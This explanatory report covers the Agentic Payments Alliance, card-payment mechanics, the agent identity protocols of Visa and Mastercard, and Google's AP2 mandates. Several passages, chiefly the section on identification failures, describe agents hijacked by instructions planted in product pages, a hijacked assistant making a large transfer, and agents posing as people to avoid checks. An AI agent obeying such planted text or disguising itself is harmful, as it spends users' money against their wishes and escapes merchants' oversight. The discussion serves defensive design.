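# The Agentic Payments Alliance formed by Rain, Visa, Mastercard and other firms

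## What was announced, and how a card payment works

The Agentic Payments Alliance (APA) is a coalition of 26 companies, nearly all in payments or digital currency, that want common rules for purchases by AI agents. Its founding members include Visa and Mastercard. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or firm. When agents choose and pay for things, people in the trade call it agentic commerce. Rain, a New York company that issues payment cards funded with stablecoins, announced the alliance on 18 August 2026 (Rain, 2026). Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

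Rain's stated reason for the alliance was that firms were still working out how to authorize agents, how to catch fraud when software does the buying, and what happens to loyalty points and rewards on those purchases. It wanted them to discuss these questions before each firm settled them alone. Sophia Goldberg, Rain's head of payments, said in American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that the same questions about protocols and risks kept coming up in separate conversations with clients and partners.

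Rain uses "authorized" for the permission that a user gives to an agent. In the card business, "authorization" already means the approval of a particular payment by the bank or firm that issued the card. "Delegation" is a clearer name for the user's permission because it avoids confusing the two.

### Who joined and who did not

By line of business, the 26 founding members sort roughly like this:

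| Line of business | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Card networks | Mastercard, Visa |
| Payment processing and routing | Evertec, Fiserv, Shift4, Yuno |
| Card-issuing and card-data technology | Basis Theory, Episode Six, Lithic, Rain |
| Stablecoins and blockchains | Avalanche, Circle, Coinflow, Monad, Rialo by Subzero Labs, Solana, Uniswap Labs |
| Wallets and key custody | Crossmint, Fireblocks, Turnkey |
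| Fraud and compliance | Chainalysis, Sardine |
| Money transfer | Remitly |
| Others | delta Network, Kala, PayOS |

A card network connects the cardholder's bank with the merchant's bank and sets the rules for payments between them. Processors handle the payment messages and bookkeeping for merchants and banks. Card-issuing technology firms supply software that other companies use to launch their own cards, and custody firms guard the cryptographic keys that control digital money. These categories overlap. Fireblocks, for example, fits equally well among the custody firms or among the digital asset companies, where *Rain launches payments alliance for agentic commerce* (Bacudo, 2026) lists it.

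The founders include no AI model developer, large retailer, large bank or consumer group. They also include no regulator or policy organization, although Farooq Malik, Rain's co-founder and chief executive, spoke of putting regulators in the same room as the industry, and The Paypers described the coalition as bringing together companies from payments, financial services, technology and policy. American Express and Capital One are also absent. Both are building their own systems for agent purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Join Rain’s Agentic Commerce Coalition*.

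These absences matter to different degrees. AI developers build the agents, so rules about how an agent identifies itself or records what the user asked for do little until developers build them into their products. Large banks issue many of the cards that agents will use and decide which payments to approve. Retailers decide whether to let agents buy from them. Processors such as Fiserv and Shift4 serve banks and merchants, so they know second-hand what those businesses want, but they also have their own interests. No one on the list represents the users whose money agents spend.

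The big networks can deal directly with some of the firms missing from the alliance. Less than three months after the alliance launched, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) covered a broad partnership between Mastercard and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A network that can settle terms directly with the largest AI developers has less need for a shared forum. A small wallet company can't do this, so it probably gains more from membership.

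### What the members promised, and the record since

Rain described the alliance as a working coalition that its founding members run together and no single company owns. The members were to write its charter and mission jointly. Rain said it expected the early work to cover shared research and frameworks, tests of emerging standards for agent identity and delegation, and advocacy on regulation.

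Rain spoke cautiously of testing emerging standards, a smaller undertaking than writing them and a much smaller one than making members follow them. It gave no deadline, budget or voting rule, and did not say what members give up by joining. The members had not yet written a charter on 18 August, so the alliance did not bind them to anything at that point.

Press coverage made the alliance sound more definite. American Banker wrote that it would act as an "EMV" equivalent, after the technical standard that lets one bank's chip card work in another bank's terminal. Rain did not make that comparison in its announcement. Manufacturers build the EMV specification into cards and terminals, whereas the alliance has so far offered a place to discuss and test other people's specifications. Goldberg described it more loosely to American Banker: "We're trying to be the unifying force in some of these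 conversations."

By early December 2026 the alliance had not published a charter, named any working groups or released any test results. It had also not announced any members beyond the original 26, although American Banker had reported that it would recruit more in the months after the launch. Less than four months is a short time for 26 companies to agree on a founding document, and they may well be meeting in private, but the original announcement is still the alliance's only public output.

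The most concrete promise was a demo day. Rain offered the alliance's founding members early access to its accelerator for young companies building agents that need to pay for things, and said that the first five startups would present their work to members. The programme's page, *Give your agents a way to spend*, listed the first group as running from August through October 2026 and the second from November 2026 through January 2027. In early December the page described a founders' dinner and a graduation but no demo day, and no account of one had appeared elsewhere.

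The accelerator's terms also suggest that the alliance is centred on Rain. Each startup gets $5,000 of credit, which it can spend only through Rain's cards or on the costs of Rain's accounts. In return, it shares transaction data with Rain. At the end of the program it moves to Rain's standard prices, with incentives for bringing in other developers, and the strongest teams become reference customers. This is an ordinary and sensible way for a payments company to find clients. The accelerator belongs to Rain, and it is so far the only activity connected to the alliance that has a timetable. Companies that want to join the alliance also write to an address at Rain.

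### Rain's business and its stake in the outcome

Farooq Malik and Charles Naut started Rain in 2021. In Sacra's *Farooq Malik and Charles Naut, co-founders of Rain, on stablecoin-backed credit cards*, they recalled cryptocurrency teams that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and still struggled to open a bank account or pay for a laptop. These teams held their money on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. A card that draws on stablecoins lets them spend such money in the ordinary economy.

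Rain raised three large rounds of funding in less than a year. The first, of $24.5 million, came in March 2025, according to Orrick's *Rain Raises $24.5 Million to Expand Stablecoin-Powered Card Issuing Globally* (2025). That month Rain also announced that it had become a principal member of Visa, which means it can issue Visa cards and settle with the network directly. It raised another $58 million in August, bringing its total to $88.5 million (Rain, 2025). In January 2026 it raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.95 billion, 17 times its valuation in March 2025 according to CryptoRank's *Stablecoin Startup Rain Raises $250M Series C at $1.95B Valuation*.

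Weiss (2026) reported in *Stablecoin startup Rain is worth $1.95 billion and plans to issue cards* that Rain had worked only with Visa until May 2026, when it added Mastercard. Malik told Weiss that this was a way to reach large institutions that already had multi-year contracts with Mastercard. When Rain asked both networks to join a coalition in August, it had worked with Visa for well over a year and with Mastercard for about three months.

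Rain is a small company beside them. Its blog article on how card payments work puts the world's card payments at over $30 trillion a year. Elsewhere on the blog, Rain cites a McKinsey estimate that stablecoin-linked cards carried $4.5 billion in 2025, or about 1.5 cents of every $100 in card payments. Rain's own share was more than $3 billion a year, according to company figures in FinTech Global's *Enterprise payments FinTech Rain secures $250m funding*. Rain is therefore large in a very small market, which gives it good reason to want a new kind of buyer.

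Rain has a commercial interest in the alliance's conclusions. It issues cards, and issuers earn a fee on each card purchase. It also sells "scoped cards", which an agent can use only within set limits. A common rule that made limited cards the normal way for agents to pay would bring Rain more business than one that had agents use cards people already hold from their banks. On its blog, Rain predicted that agents will pay one another in stablecoins and use cards "to touch the real economy". Both of its main products would sell well if that happened.

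Other members have commercial ties to Rain. Rain formed a partnership with Lithic eleven months before the launch (Rain, 2025). Chainalysis screens the wallets behind Rain's cards for links to crime, and a Rain subsidiary runs a rewards programme for University of Michigan sports fans on infrastructure built on Avalanche. None of this shows that the alliance will favour Rain. Visa and Mastercard are far too large for Rain to control, and both have pursued stablecoins through other firms. According to Weiss, Visa had expanded its work with Rain's competitor Bridge, which belongs to the payments company Stripe, while Mastercard had agreed to buy the stablecoin firm BVNK for up to $1.8 billion. "No single company should get to decide how agents transact," Malik said at the launch. Readers can check that against the charter, once there is one, because it should show who votes and who can block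 a decision.

Rain was also expanding its own business. On 5 October 2026 it applied to a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for permission to open a national trust bank (PYMNTS, *Rain Seeks OCC’s Approval to Create National Trust Bank*, 2026). The bank would hold assets for institutions and could issue stablecoins, which Rain now gets from other companies. Circle, a fellow founding member, is one of the largest issuers of dollar stablecoins, so the two could become competitors. On 10 November Rain launched Agent Vaults, a payment product for agents (Rain, 2026). In early December it announced that it had bought Dipocket, which holds a European licence to issue electronic money and gives Rain the means to offer accounts and locally issued cards across the European Economic Area (Rain, 2026).

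### An $80 lamp, from checkout to chargeback

Any rules the alliance agrees on will have to work with the existing card system, at least for purchases from ordinary shops. A card payment follows a fixed sequence of steps, shown here in an example with round numbers.

Suppose a woman buys an $80 desk lamp from an online shop with her credit card. The payment involves four parties besides her. The shop is the merchant. The acquirer is the bank or payment firm that accepts card payments on the shop's behalf, and the issuer is the bank or firm that gave her the card. The card network, such as Visa, connects the acquirer and the issuer.

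She types in her card details and presses the button. The shop passes the details to its acquirer, the acquirer passes them to the network, and the network passes them to her issuer. The issuer checks that the account is valid, that she has at least $80 of credit left and that the purchase does not look like fraud. It then sends its answer back along the same path. The whole exchange, called authorization, takes about two seconds. No money has moved yet, but the issuer has set aside $80 of her credit and told the shop that it will pay.

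The fraud check is harder online than in a shop, where the chip proves that the genuine card is present. Online, the issuer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the billing address, the device, the place it connects from and how the purchase compares with her past spending. If the issuer is still unsure, it can ask her for a one-time code or a fingerprint on her phone before approving the payment.

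The next step is clearing. Once the shop is ready to send the lamp, it submits the purchase for payment. The acquirer bundles it with the day's other purchases and sends the list to the network. The network adds up what each bank owes and is due, and reduces it to one sum per bank. If one bank owes another $80 for a lamp and is due $50 from it for a pair of shoes, only $30 has to change hands. Across thousands of banks and billions of purchases, this greatly reduces the amount of money that has to move.

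Settlement is the step in which banks that owe money pay the network, and the network pays the banks that are due money. Rain estimates that about $80 billion is settled this way every day. In the United States, most of this money moves through two older systems, ACH and Fedwire, which Rain says stop at night, at weekends and on public holidays. If the woman buys her lamp on a Friday evening, the money moves on Monday, or on Tuesday if Monday is a public holiday. Her issuer pays first and collects from her when her credit card bill is due. With a debit card, the money would come straight from her bank account.

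The shop does not receive the full $80. In the United States, it pays roughly 2 to 3 per cent in fees, or $1.60 to $2.40 here. The network and the processor each keep a small part, and the rest, called interchange, goes to the issuer. Interchange covers the issuer's risk and the cost of running the card, and funds most of the cash back and airline miles that cardholders get. Any plan for rewards on purchases made by an agent is therefore partly a proposal for how to divide these fees.

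Most purchases end there. But if the lamp never arrives, or the woman does not recognize the $80 charge on her statement, she can complain to her issuer, which can start a chargeback to reverse the payment. The issuer claims the $80 back from the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence that the sale was valid, such as a delivery record or proof that the order came from a device she had used before. If the issuer and acquirer still disagree, the network decides. A shop that loses the dispute forfeits the $80, usually pays a fee, and often does not get the lamp back.

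Cardholders usually dispute a payment either because they did not make the purchase or because something was wrong with the goods or service they bought. The reason determines what evidence counts and, in many cases, which side pays.

### Payment tokens and stablecoins

Two things called tokens come up constantly in this field, and they have almost nothing to do with each other.

A payment token is a number that substitutes for a card number. When someone adds a card to a phone, the phone usually stores a token instead of the number printed on the card. The network creates the token, keeps a private record of which card it stands for, and can restrict it to that phone. Online shops can also hold tokens, each restricted to one merchant. If the woman's lamp shop had stored a token, it would have sent the token with the $80 request, and the network would have looked up the real card before asking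 the issuer. A thief who stole tokens from the shop's database could not use them anywhere else. Because a network can tie a token to one device or merchant, it can in principle tie one to a single agent, which is why plans for agentic commerce often include payment tokens.

A stablecoin is money, or at least a claim on money. Its issuer holds reserves, which for the large dollar coins are mostly US government debt, and promises to redeem each coin for a dollar. The coin keeps its value as long as people can rely on that promise. People can send stablecoins over blockchains at any time. According to Rain, more than $290 billion of dollar stablecoins were in circulation in 2026.

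Suppose the woman buys the same lamp with a stablecoin card like those Rain issues, and has 1,000 USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, in her wallet. The request takes the same route through the acquirer and network, but the issuer checks her stablecoins instead of a bank balance or credit line. Under a system Rain was testing in autumn 2026, when the purchase is approved, 80 USDC moves into a collateral contract, a small program on the blockchain that holds the coins as security, leaving 920 in her wallet. Rain pays the network for the lamp, then repays itself from the 80 USDC. The shop sees an ordinary Visa purchase and is paid in dollars.

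The change is in settlement, which cardholders don't see. Visa began to accept USDC from card issuers in 2021, and Mastercard followed. An issuer that settles in stablecoins can pay every day, including weekends and holidays. Rain gives the example of a card programme whose customers spend $1 million a day. Before a three-day weekend, a conventional issuer needs $4 million on hand to cover Friday through Monday. An issuer that pays daily can use most of that money for other things. Rain sells the stablecoin alternative, but its arithmetic is sound and explains why firms with little spare cash find stablecoin cards attractive.

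A person or an agent can also skip the card and send stablecoins directly from one wallet to another. This transfer involves no issuer, acquirer or card network, so there is no card fee. It also lacks the dispute procedure that cards have, which took decades to build. Unless somebody adds one, nobody will be there to reverse the payment if the lamp does not arrive.

### When an agent buys the lamp

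Suppose the woman gives the job to an agent. She tells it to find a desk lamp for under $100 that can arrive by Friday, then goes to bed. The agent compares shops, picks the $80 lamp and checks out.

Clearing and settlement work the same way whether a person or an agent made the purchase. The network still nets the $80 against other transactions. Agents cause problems at the two ends of the purchase and in the issuer's decision to approve or decline it. The cause, according to Google's specification for agent purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is that today's payment systems rely on "a human user directly interacting with a trusted interface", such as a shop's website or a payment app. Authentication, authorization and liability all depend on that interaction.

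Many shops try to keep automated visitors out of checkout, because in the past these were mostly scrapers and thieves testing stolen cards. The woman's agent is also an automated visitor, but it is there to buy something. The shop also treats pressing the final button as her consent to the price and terms on the screen, even though she never saw the screen this time.

The one-time code creates a different problem. If the issuer sends the code to her phone, the purchase has to wait until she wakes up, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. If the agent can read her messages and enter the code itself, the purchase goes through, but the code no longer proves that she was there. The issuer's other evidence is also weaker. The issuer knows what her purchases look like from her phone, her home connection and her usual hours, but the agent may be running at three in the morning in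 a data centre hundreds of miles away, on the same machines as thousands of other people's agents.

Purchases by AI agents make disputes harder to classify. Suppose a cardholder's agent orders a floor lamp by mistake and she complains to her issuer. She didn't make the purchase herself, but it wasn't theft, because she asked the agent to shop with her card. The shop did nothing wrong, since it delivered what the agent ordered. Her complaint is that the agent went beyond what she allowed, and this doesn't fit well under either of the usual kinds of reason for a dispute, theft or a fault by the shop.

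Delegation and authorization are separate steps. Delegation happens between the user and the agent before the purchase, and can cover many purchases at once. Authorization happens between the merchant's side and the issuer, once for each payment. The issuer's approval does not establish that the user allowed the agent to make the purchase, or that the purchase is what the user intended. Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, describes agents as executing transactions "under delegated authority". The FIDO Alliance has set up working groups on agent authentication and on payments, and its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said that people need to trust that an agent's actions are authorized and reflect what they intended.

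Either the delegation or the authorization can fail while the other succeeds. If the issuer declines the $80 lamp because the order came from an unfamiliar data centre at night, the delegation was valid but the authorization failed. The woman has no lamp on the way, and the shop has lost a sale. Misleading text on a seller's page could also lead the agent to order two lamps for $160. Her card is valid and she has enough credit, so the issuer approves. The payment was properly authorized in the card system's terms, but she never allowed that purchase.

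Card limits help with part of this. In Rain's *Virtual cards for agents & humans*, the user directs the agent and sets its limits, Rain issues a card for that one transaction, the agent pays with it, and Rain cancels the card. A $100 limit would have stopped the purchase of the two lamps, but not of an $80 toaster from the same shop. An ordinary authorization request follows a message standard that, as Rain notes, dates from 1987. The request identifies the card, the amount and the merchant, but has no standard place for what the user asked the agent to buy, so the issuer would have approved the toaster as readily as the lamp.

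## Telling a trusted shopping agent from a hostile bot

The lamp shop wants to let in the woman's agent and keep out scrapers and card thieves, but the agent looks a lot like the thieves' software. It runs on a rented server, moves through pages faster than a person would and heads for the checkout.

Shops have long sorted automated visitors by indirect signs, and Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes the weaknesses of each. A shop can keep a list of trusted internet addresses, but agents run in data centres where their addresses change often. It can check the name that every browser or program sends with its requests, but a hostile bot can send any name. It can show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop software, but that also stops legitimate agents.

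The issuer meets the same problem when the payment request arrives. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, argues that without its usual evidence about the buyer, the issuer must either decline good purchases or approve them on weaker signals. Relaxing the checks for everyone would be risky. The piece cites Visa's count of malicious transactions started by bots, which rose 25 per cent over six months in 2025, and 40 per cent in the United States.

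Businesses disagree about what to do in the meantime. Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention, polled 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain. Forty-eight per cent said they allowed legitimate agent traffic by default and relied on monitoring afterwards, while 31 per cent blocked it unless they had explicitly allowed it, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Only 40 per cent of the respondents worked at banks or fintechs, although American Banker's August article on the alliance called the poll "bank research". The question also covered agents that only browse, so the 48 per cent would not necessarily let an agent pay.

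The one result Darwinium reported separately for banks was that 52 per cent could not tell good agent traffic from bad, against an average of about 40 per cent. The bank figure comes from fewer than 200 people. Respondents also estimated that blocking legitimate bots cost them an average of $3 million a year in lost revenue. Darwinium sells a remedy and gains from large numbers, and a business can only guess at sales it never made. The split over policy is easier to believe, since a fraud manager should know whether the company blocks agents.

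A larger survey, of banks only, questioned 1,440 fraud and compliance leaders in 25 countries. If agents come to start transactions often, 72 per cent expected great difficulty in telling legitimate AI activity from malicious or manipulated activity, according to KBI Media's *World banking leaders see AI agents as industry’s greatest vulnerability*. In Darwinium's survey, the most common obstacle to managing agent traffic was authenticating agents and tying them to an identity, which 46 per cent named (The Paypers' *Darwinium research exposes fraud blind spots as agentic commerce grows*).

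### How Visa's protocol works

Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. The protocol lets a shop ask an agent for proof of who it is instead of guessing from indirect signs. The two companies announced it on 14 October 2025 with twelve partners, including Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*.

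The proof depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The company that runs the agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key.

The first step is registration, which requires the agent's operator to satisfy Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agent purchases. According to Mastercard, the card networks' certification covers whether the agent properly confirms who its user is, pays with tokens without ever handling the real card number, accurately records what the user asked for, and follows privacy rules. The operator also creates a pair of keys and places the public one in Visa's directory.

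The agent then signs each request to the shop and adds two headers, lines of information that travel with a web request. One header lists what the agent has signed and on what terms, and the other contains the signature. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, gives a sample request in which the agent signs the shop's domain and the address of the page it wants. The terms include the time of signing, the expiry time, the name of the key and a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

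The signature therefore works only for that page of that shop. The agent can also send information about the payment and about the customer, such as whether she already has an account there. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes the payment information as optional.

The shop, or more often a company such as Cloudflare working for it, checks the request before it reaches the shop's computers. According to Lohe and Allen, Cloudflare first confirms that both headers are there, then finds the named key, fetching it from the public directory if it has no copy. It checks that the signature has not expired, that the nonce is new and that the tag is right for what the agent is doing. Finally, it uses the request it received to rebuild the text the agent should have signed, and tests the signature against that text with the public key. The test fails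 if anyone has altered a signed part of the request along the way.

The time limit and the nonce are there in case a thief copies one of the agent's signed requests to the lamp shop. The signature on the copy is genuine, so the thief could try to use it again.

| What the thief does with the copy | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Sends it to the same page a minute later | The shop has already seen that nonce |
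| Sends it the next morning | The signature has expired |
| Sends it to another shop or another page | The signature covers the original domain and page |
| Changes the nonce or the expiry time first | The signature no longer matches the request |

Mastercard tells merchants to refuse any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes. The short limit saves merchants work, because they can delete each nonce after eight minutes and rely on the expiry time to reject copies. A large merchant has to share its list of nonces among all its servers, or a thief could send a copied request to a server that had not seen the original.

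### Mastercard's version

Mastercard published its own framework on the same day as Visa. Both are built on Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is developing. According to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before allowing it to make purchases on its network. It then gives the agent "agentic tokens", payment tokens that Mastercard can trace to that agent. The agent enters the token in the shop's ordinary card form.

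These tokens matter because the issuer needs a sign that an agent is buying. The signature reaches the shop, but the payment then travels the usual card route without it. Mastercard does not let agents use a card that the customer has saved with a shop, because the issuer could not tell such a purchase from one the customer made herself. Visa's programme also uses tokens, so the two systems are more alike than their names suggest. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, launched a product in January 2026 that lets issuers consider information about the agent alongside the card details. EMVCo, the networks' joint standards body, is also working on specifications for agent payments.

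The remaining differences are small, but they can stop a purchase. Visa has one tag for browsing and another for paying, while Mastercard uses a single tag for both. The sample code in Mastercard's guide accepts Visa's two tags but not Mastercard's, so a shop that copied it unchanged would reject every agent using Mastercard's tag. The guide's sample request is also valid for an hour, so it would fail the eight-minute rule.

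Shared tests would catch mistakes like these, and the alliance planned tests of agent identification among its first projects. It could build on an experimental toolkit from a Cloudflare engineer, which runs 11 tests on a shop's system, including a repeated request, an expired signature and an agent that uses its browsing tag at the checkout. So far the toolkit covers only Visa's protocol. A useful common test would send both networks' agents to the same shop and count how many legitimate agents the shop turned away.

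### Know Your Agent

Visa and Mastercard keep separate directories, so an operator that wants its agent to use both networks has to register twice. American Express has a third programme. On 10 September 2026, about three weeks after the alliance launched, Visa and Mastercard said they would work with Ant International to reduce this duplication. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects digital wallets with merchants. The three companies called the project Know Your Agent, after the "know your customer" checks banks make on new clients.

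Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) describes how the three companies want each network to recognize signs of trust from the others. They would link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, so that others could trace who was behind it. They would also assess agents against common requirements for security and behaviour, and keep monitoring agents' transactions after certification.

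Each network keeps its own process for verifying agents and making decisions, so Visa could refuse to admit an agent even if it knew the agent met the shared requirements. Ant also has a private Agent Trust Rating, which determines how much an agent may do without supervision, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. The three firms did not say they would share such ratings.

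Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to TechFeed. In the joint announcement, the firms said only that they would "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". Both statements could be true if the networks accept one another's background checks but make separate decisions about payments. Even that would save small developers a good deal of paperwork.

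The work will run through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank set up for financial firms and researchers, and will cover payments in Singapore, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. The alliance has no announced role in it. Visa and Mastercard, the alliance's two largest members, are thus pursuing one of its main subjects outside it, with a regulator involved and with Ant International, a wallet company that has not joined.

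### Registries, signatures and certificates

Visa and Mastercard combine a central registry, signed requests and certification. A common rule could use any of these without the others.

A central registry is convenient for shops. The lamp shop can't investigate every company that builds an agent, but it can look up a key in Visa's directory. If an operator turns out to be dishonest, Visa can remove its key in one place. The drawback is that Visa also decides who gets in. It has little commercial reason to vouch for an agent that pays in stablecoins and never uses a Visa card, although several of the alliance's members want agents to pay that way.

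Signed requests can work without a registry. ChatGPT's agent mode signs its requests with a generic tag, and OpenAI publishes the public key on ChatGPT's website. A shop can then be sure that a request came from ChatGPT, although no card network has vouched for it. This method costs little and is open to anyone with a website, including thieves, who can sign requests under their own names. A signature from an unfamiliar name therefore gives the shop little reason to trust the agent, so well-known AI companies benefit most.

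Certification addresses the weakness of a signature alone, because someone has examined the operator and knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. But certification takes time and money, and a certificate describes the agent only as it was when examined. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an agent that followed instructions carefully in March may behave differently in June. This is a good reason for the Know Your Agent partners to include monitoring in their plan.

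Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes a blockchain registry that no company controls. It would give each agent a portable identity, and two further registries would hold feedback and independent checks of the agent's work. No card network could shut out a competitor. But a listing would show only that somebody had created an identity, and a dishonest operator could fill its record with praise from fake customers. For card purchases, a registry with a responsible owner seems better, provided the owner publishes the admission rules and lets rejected developers appeal.

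### Where identification fails

A thief who steals an operator's private key can sign requests as its agent, and the requests will pass every check. The thief still needs a card or payment token to pay, but someone who already has stolen card numbers could use the key to get past the shop's defences against bots. Deloitte cites a related lapse in which Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database unsecured. Hackers could have used the exposed data to impersonate other people's agents.

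The remedy for a stolen key is to withdraw it, but shops may not notice at once. Cloudflare's toolkit keeps copies of public keys, partly so that agents can keep shopping if Visa's directory goes down. Until a copy expires, the toolkit would accept a key that Visa had just withdrawn. Keeping copies longer protects against outages but gives a thief more time. A common rule should limit how long it takes, after a theft is reported, for every shop to refuse the key. Anyone could withdraw a dummy key to test whether the system met that limit.

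A hijacked agent is harder to deal with because the key and the operator are both genuine. The attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, perhaps in a product description, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that payment protocols authenticate the parties and link documents without inspecting the contents of the merchant's page. Digital Transactions (2026) describes a similar case in which a customer lets an AI assistant handle some financial tasks, someone hijacks it to make a large transfer, and the bank approves the transfer because the credentials are valid. Withdrawing the key would be a clumsy response because it would also cut off every other customer whose agent used it.

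Registration can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes a growing number of agents that people run on their own computers, often with free software such as OpenClaw. These agents have no credentials from the card networks. Mastercard says they represent real customers and urges merchants not to block them. It suggests letting them browse freely and adding checks when they try to pay.

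One of the suggested checks is 3-D Secure, which issuers use to ask the cardholder to confirm an online payment, for instance with the one-time code described earlier. Mastercard warns in the same guidance that agents usually fail this check because they cannot complete it for the cardholder, and it tells merchants to skip the check for certified agents. A shop that follows this advice may therefore let a home-run agent choose the lamp and then stop it at the checkout.

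Shops may not want customers who use agents they run at home. According to Mastercard, a federal court ruled in March 2026, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, that a user's consent does not give an agent permission to use a merchant's site. On that reading, a shop may refuse any agent, certified or not. The Know Your Agent partners allow an agent to be linked to a cardholder instead of a company, which leaves some room for agents run at home. Whether this helps will depend on what the cardholder has to do to register. A common rule should be judged partly on whether a single developer can register within days and at little cost.

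An agent can also avoid all of this by posing as a person. If it runs on the woman's laptop and uses her browser, the shop sees her device and her home connection. The shop cannot refuse every unsigned request, because its human customers do not sign theirs. Signatures identify only the agents that choose to sign. Hostile bots can pose as people too, so the shop still has to find them among the visitors who do not sign. The more trouble the shop makes for agents that openly identify themselves but lack a certificate, the more reason their owners have to disguise them.

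### Does identity come first?

In his letter to shareholders, American Express chief executive Stephen Squeri named four problems that agentic commerce must solve: identity, authorization, fraud risk and liability. American Banker's opinion piece argues that identity comes first because everything else depends on it. Its main evidence is early online shopping, when the industry introduced card payments before it had good defences against fraud, and the losses ran to billions. It argues that the same thing is happening now, as companies race to let agents pay before anyone can reliably identify them.

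The history is a good reason to build the checks early, but a weaker one to start with the agent's identity. 3-D Secure, which the industry built in response to online fraud, checks the cardholder and didn't require anyone to certify the browser. For a small purchase, a card with a $100 limit caps the loss whether or not the shop knows which agent is using it. Identity matters more when somebody has to trace a fault, stop a dishonest operator or decide who pays for a mistake.

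It also leaves open the most important question about a purchase, which is whether it is what the user wanted. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says a merchant can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". But the agent signs with its operator's key, and the user signs nothing at that point. Visa's wider programme does ask the user to confirm with a passkey, for example by using her fingerprint on her phone. That is better evidence that she agreed to let the agent pay, but it does not show that the agent understood her.

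The mistaken order for two lamps would therefore pass every check. The agent's key is in the directory, the signature is two seconds old, the nonce is new and the tag marks the request as a payment. The shop can be confident that a registered agent sent the request. To find out that the woman wanted one lamp for under $100, the shop would need a mandate, a separate record of what she allowed the agent to buy.

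## Recording what the user allowed the agent to buy

An issuer can tell that an agent's card is valid, but it never sees the user's instructions. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* contrasts a customer whose intention is clear when they tap a card with an agent that reorders groceries on instructions given hours or days earlier.

Suppose the woman liked her lamp and now has the agent buy her groceries, with a limit of $300 a month. In October the agent places orders at four shops, for $70, $95, $90 and $60. The fourth order brings the total to $315. Her card has plenty of credit, and every order looks like ordinary food shopping. The fourth shop sees only an order for $60, and the issuer doesn't know about the $300 limit.

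### The parts of a mandate

A mandate would record what she allowed. It needs five parts, and leaving any of them out creates a different problem.

| Part | In the grocery example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The woman | A thief could write a mandate in her name |
| Which agent may use it | Her shopping agent, identified by its public key | Another agent could use a copy |
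| What the agent may buy | Groceries | The agent could buy a toaster |
| How much it may spend | $300 in total | The agent could use up her credit |
| Until when | The end of October | An old mandate could still work next year |

Google and Mastercard make the mandate a signed document rather than an entry in a company's own database. The signature uses the same kind of key pair that agents use to sign their requests to shops, so a shop can check the mandate without relying on the agent's claims about it.

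### Google's design

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, which uses two linked mandates for each purchase. The shop receives the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the means of payment. The shop's payment processor also checks the payment mandate, as does the card network if one is involved. Older articles use the names from AP2's first version, which had an "intent mandate" for instructions the user left for the agent and a "cart mandate" for a basket the user had approved.

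Suppose the woman is at her phone when the agent fills the $70 basket. The shop sends the agent a signed copy of the order. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no AI model. She reads the order there and approves it, perhaps with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for that order. The agent then gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the order before taking the money. The shop and its processor send back signed receipts.

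Both mandates contain a short code, called a hash, computed from the text of the shop's signed order. Changing even one price produces a different code, so nobody can attach her approval to another basket. AP2 calls these mandates "closed" because they leave the agent nothing to decide. They add fairly little in this case because she has seen the order herself, and AP2 accepts that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

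Mandates are more useful when the user is away. Before she leaves, she approves "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and a set of limits instead of a finished order. Before she approves them, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks she wants, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Once the agent has filled a basket, it signs closed mandates with its private key and presents them together with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider check that the agent's key is the one she approved and that the order fits the limits. A thief who copied the open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

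| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | The finished order and its price | Limits on future orders |
| Who approves the finished order | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the shop receives | A closed checkout mandate | Open and closed checkout mandates |
| What the credential provider receives | A closed payment mandate | Open and closed payment mandates |

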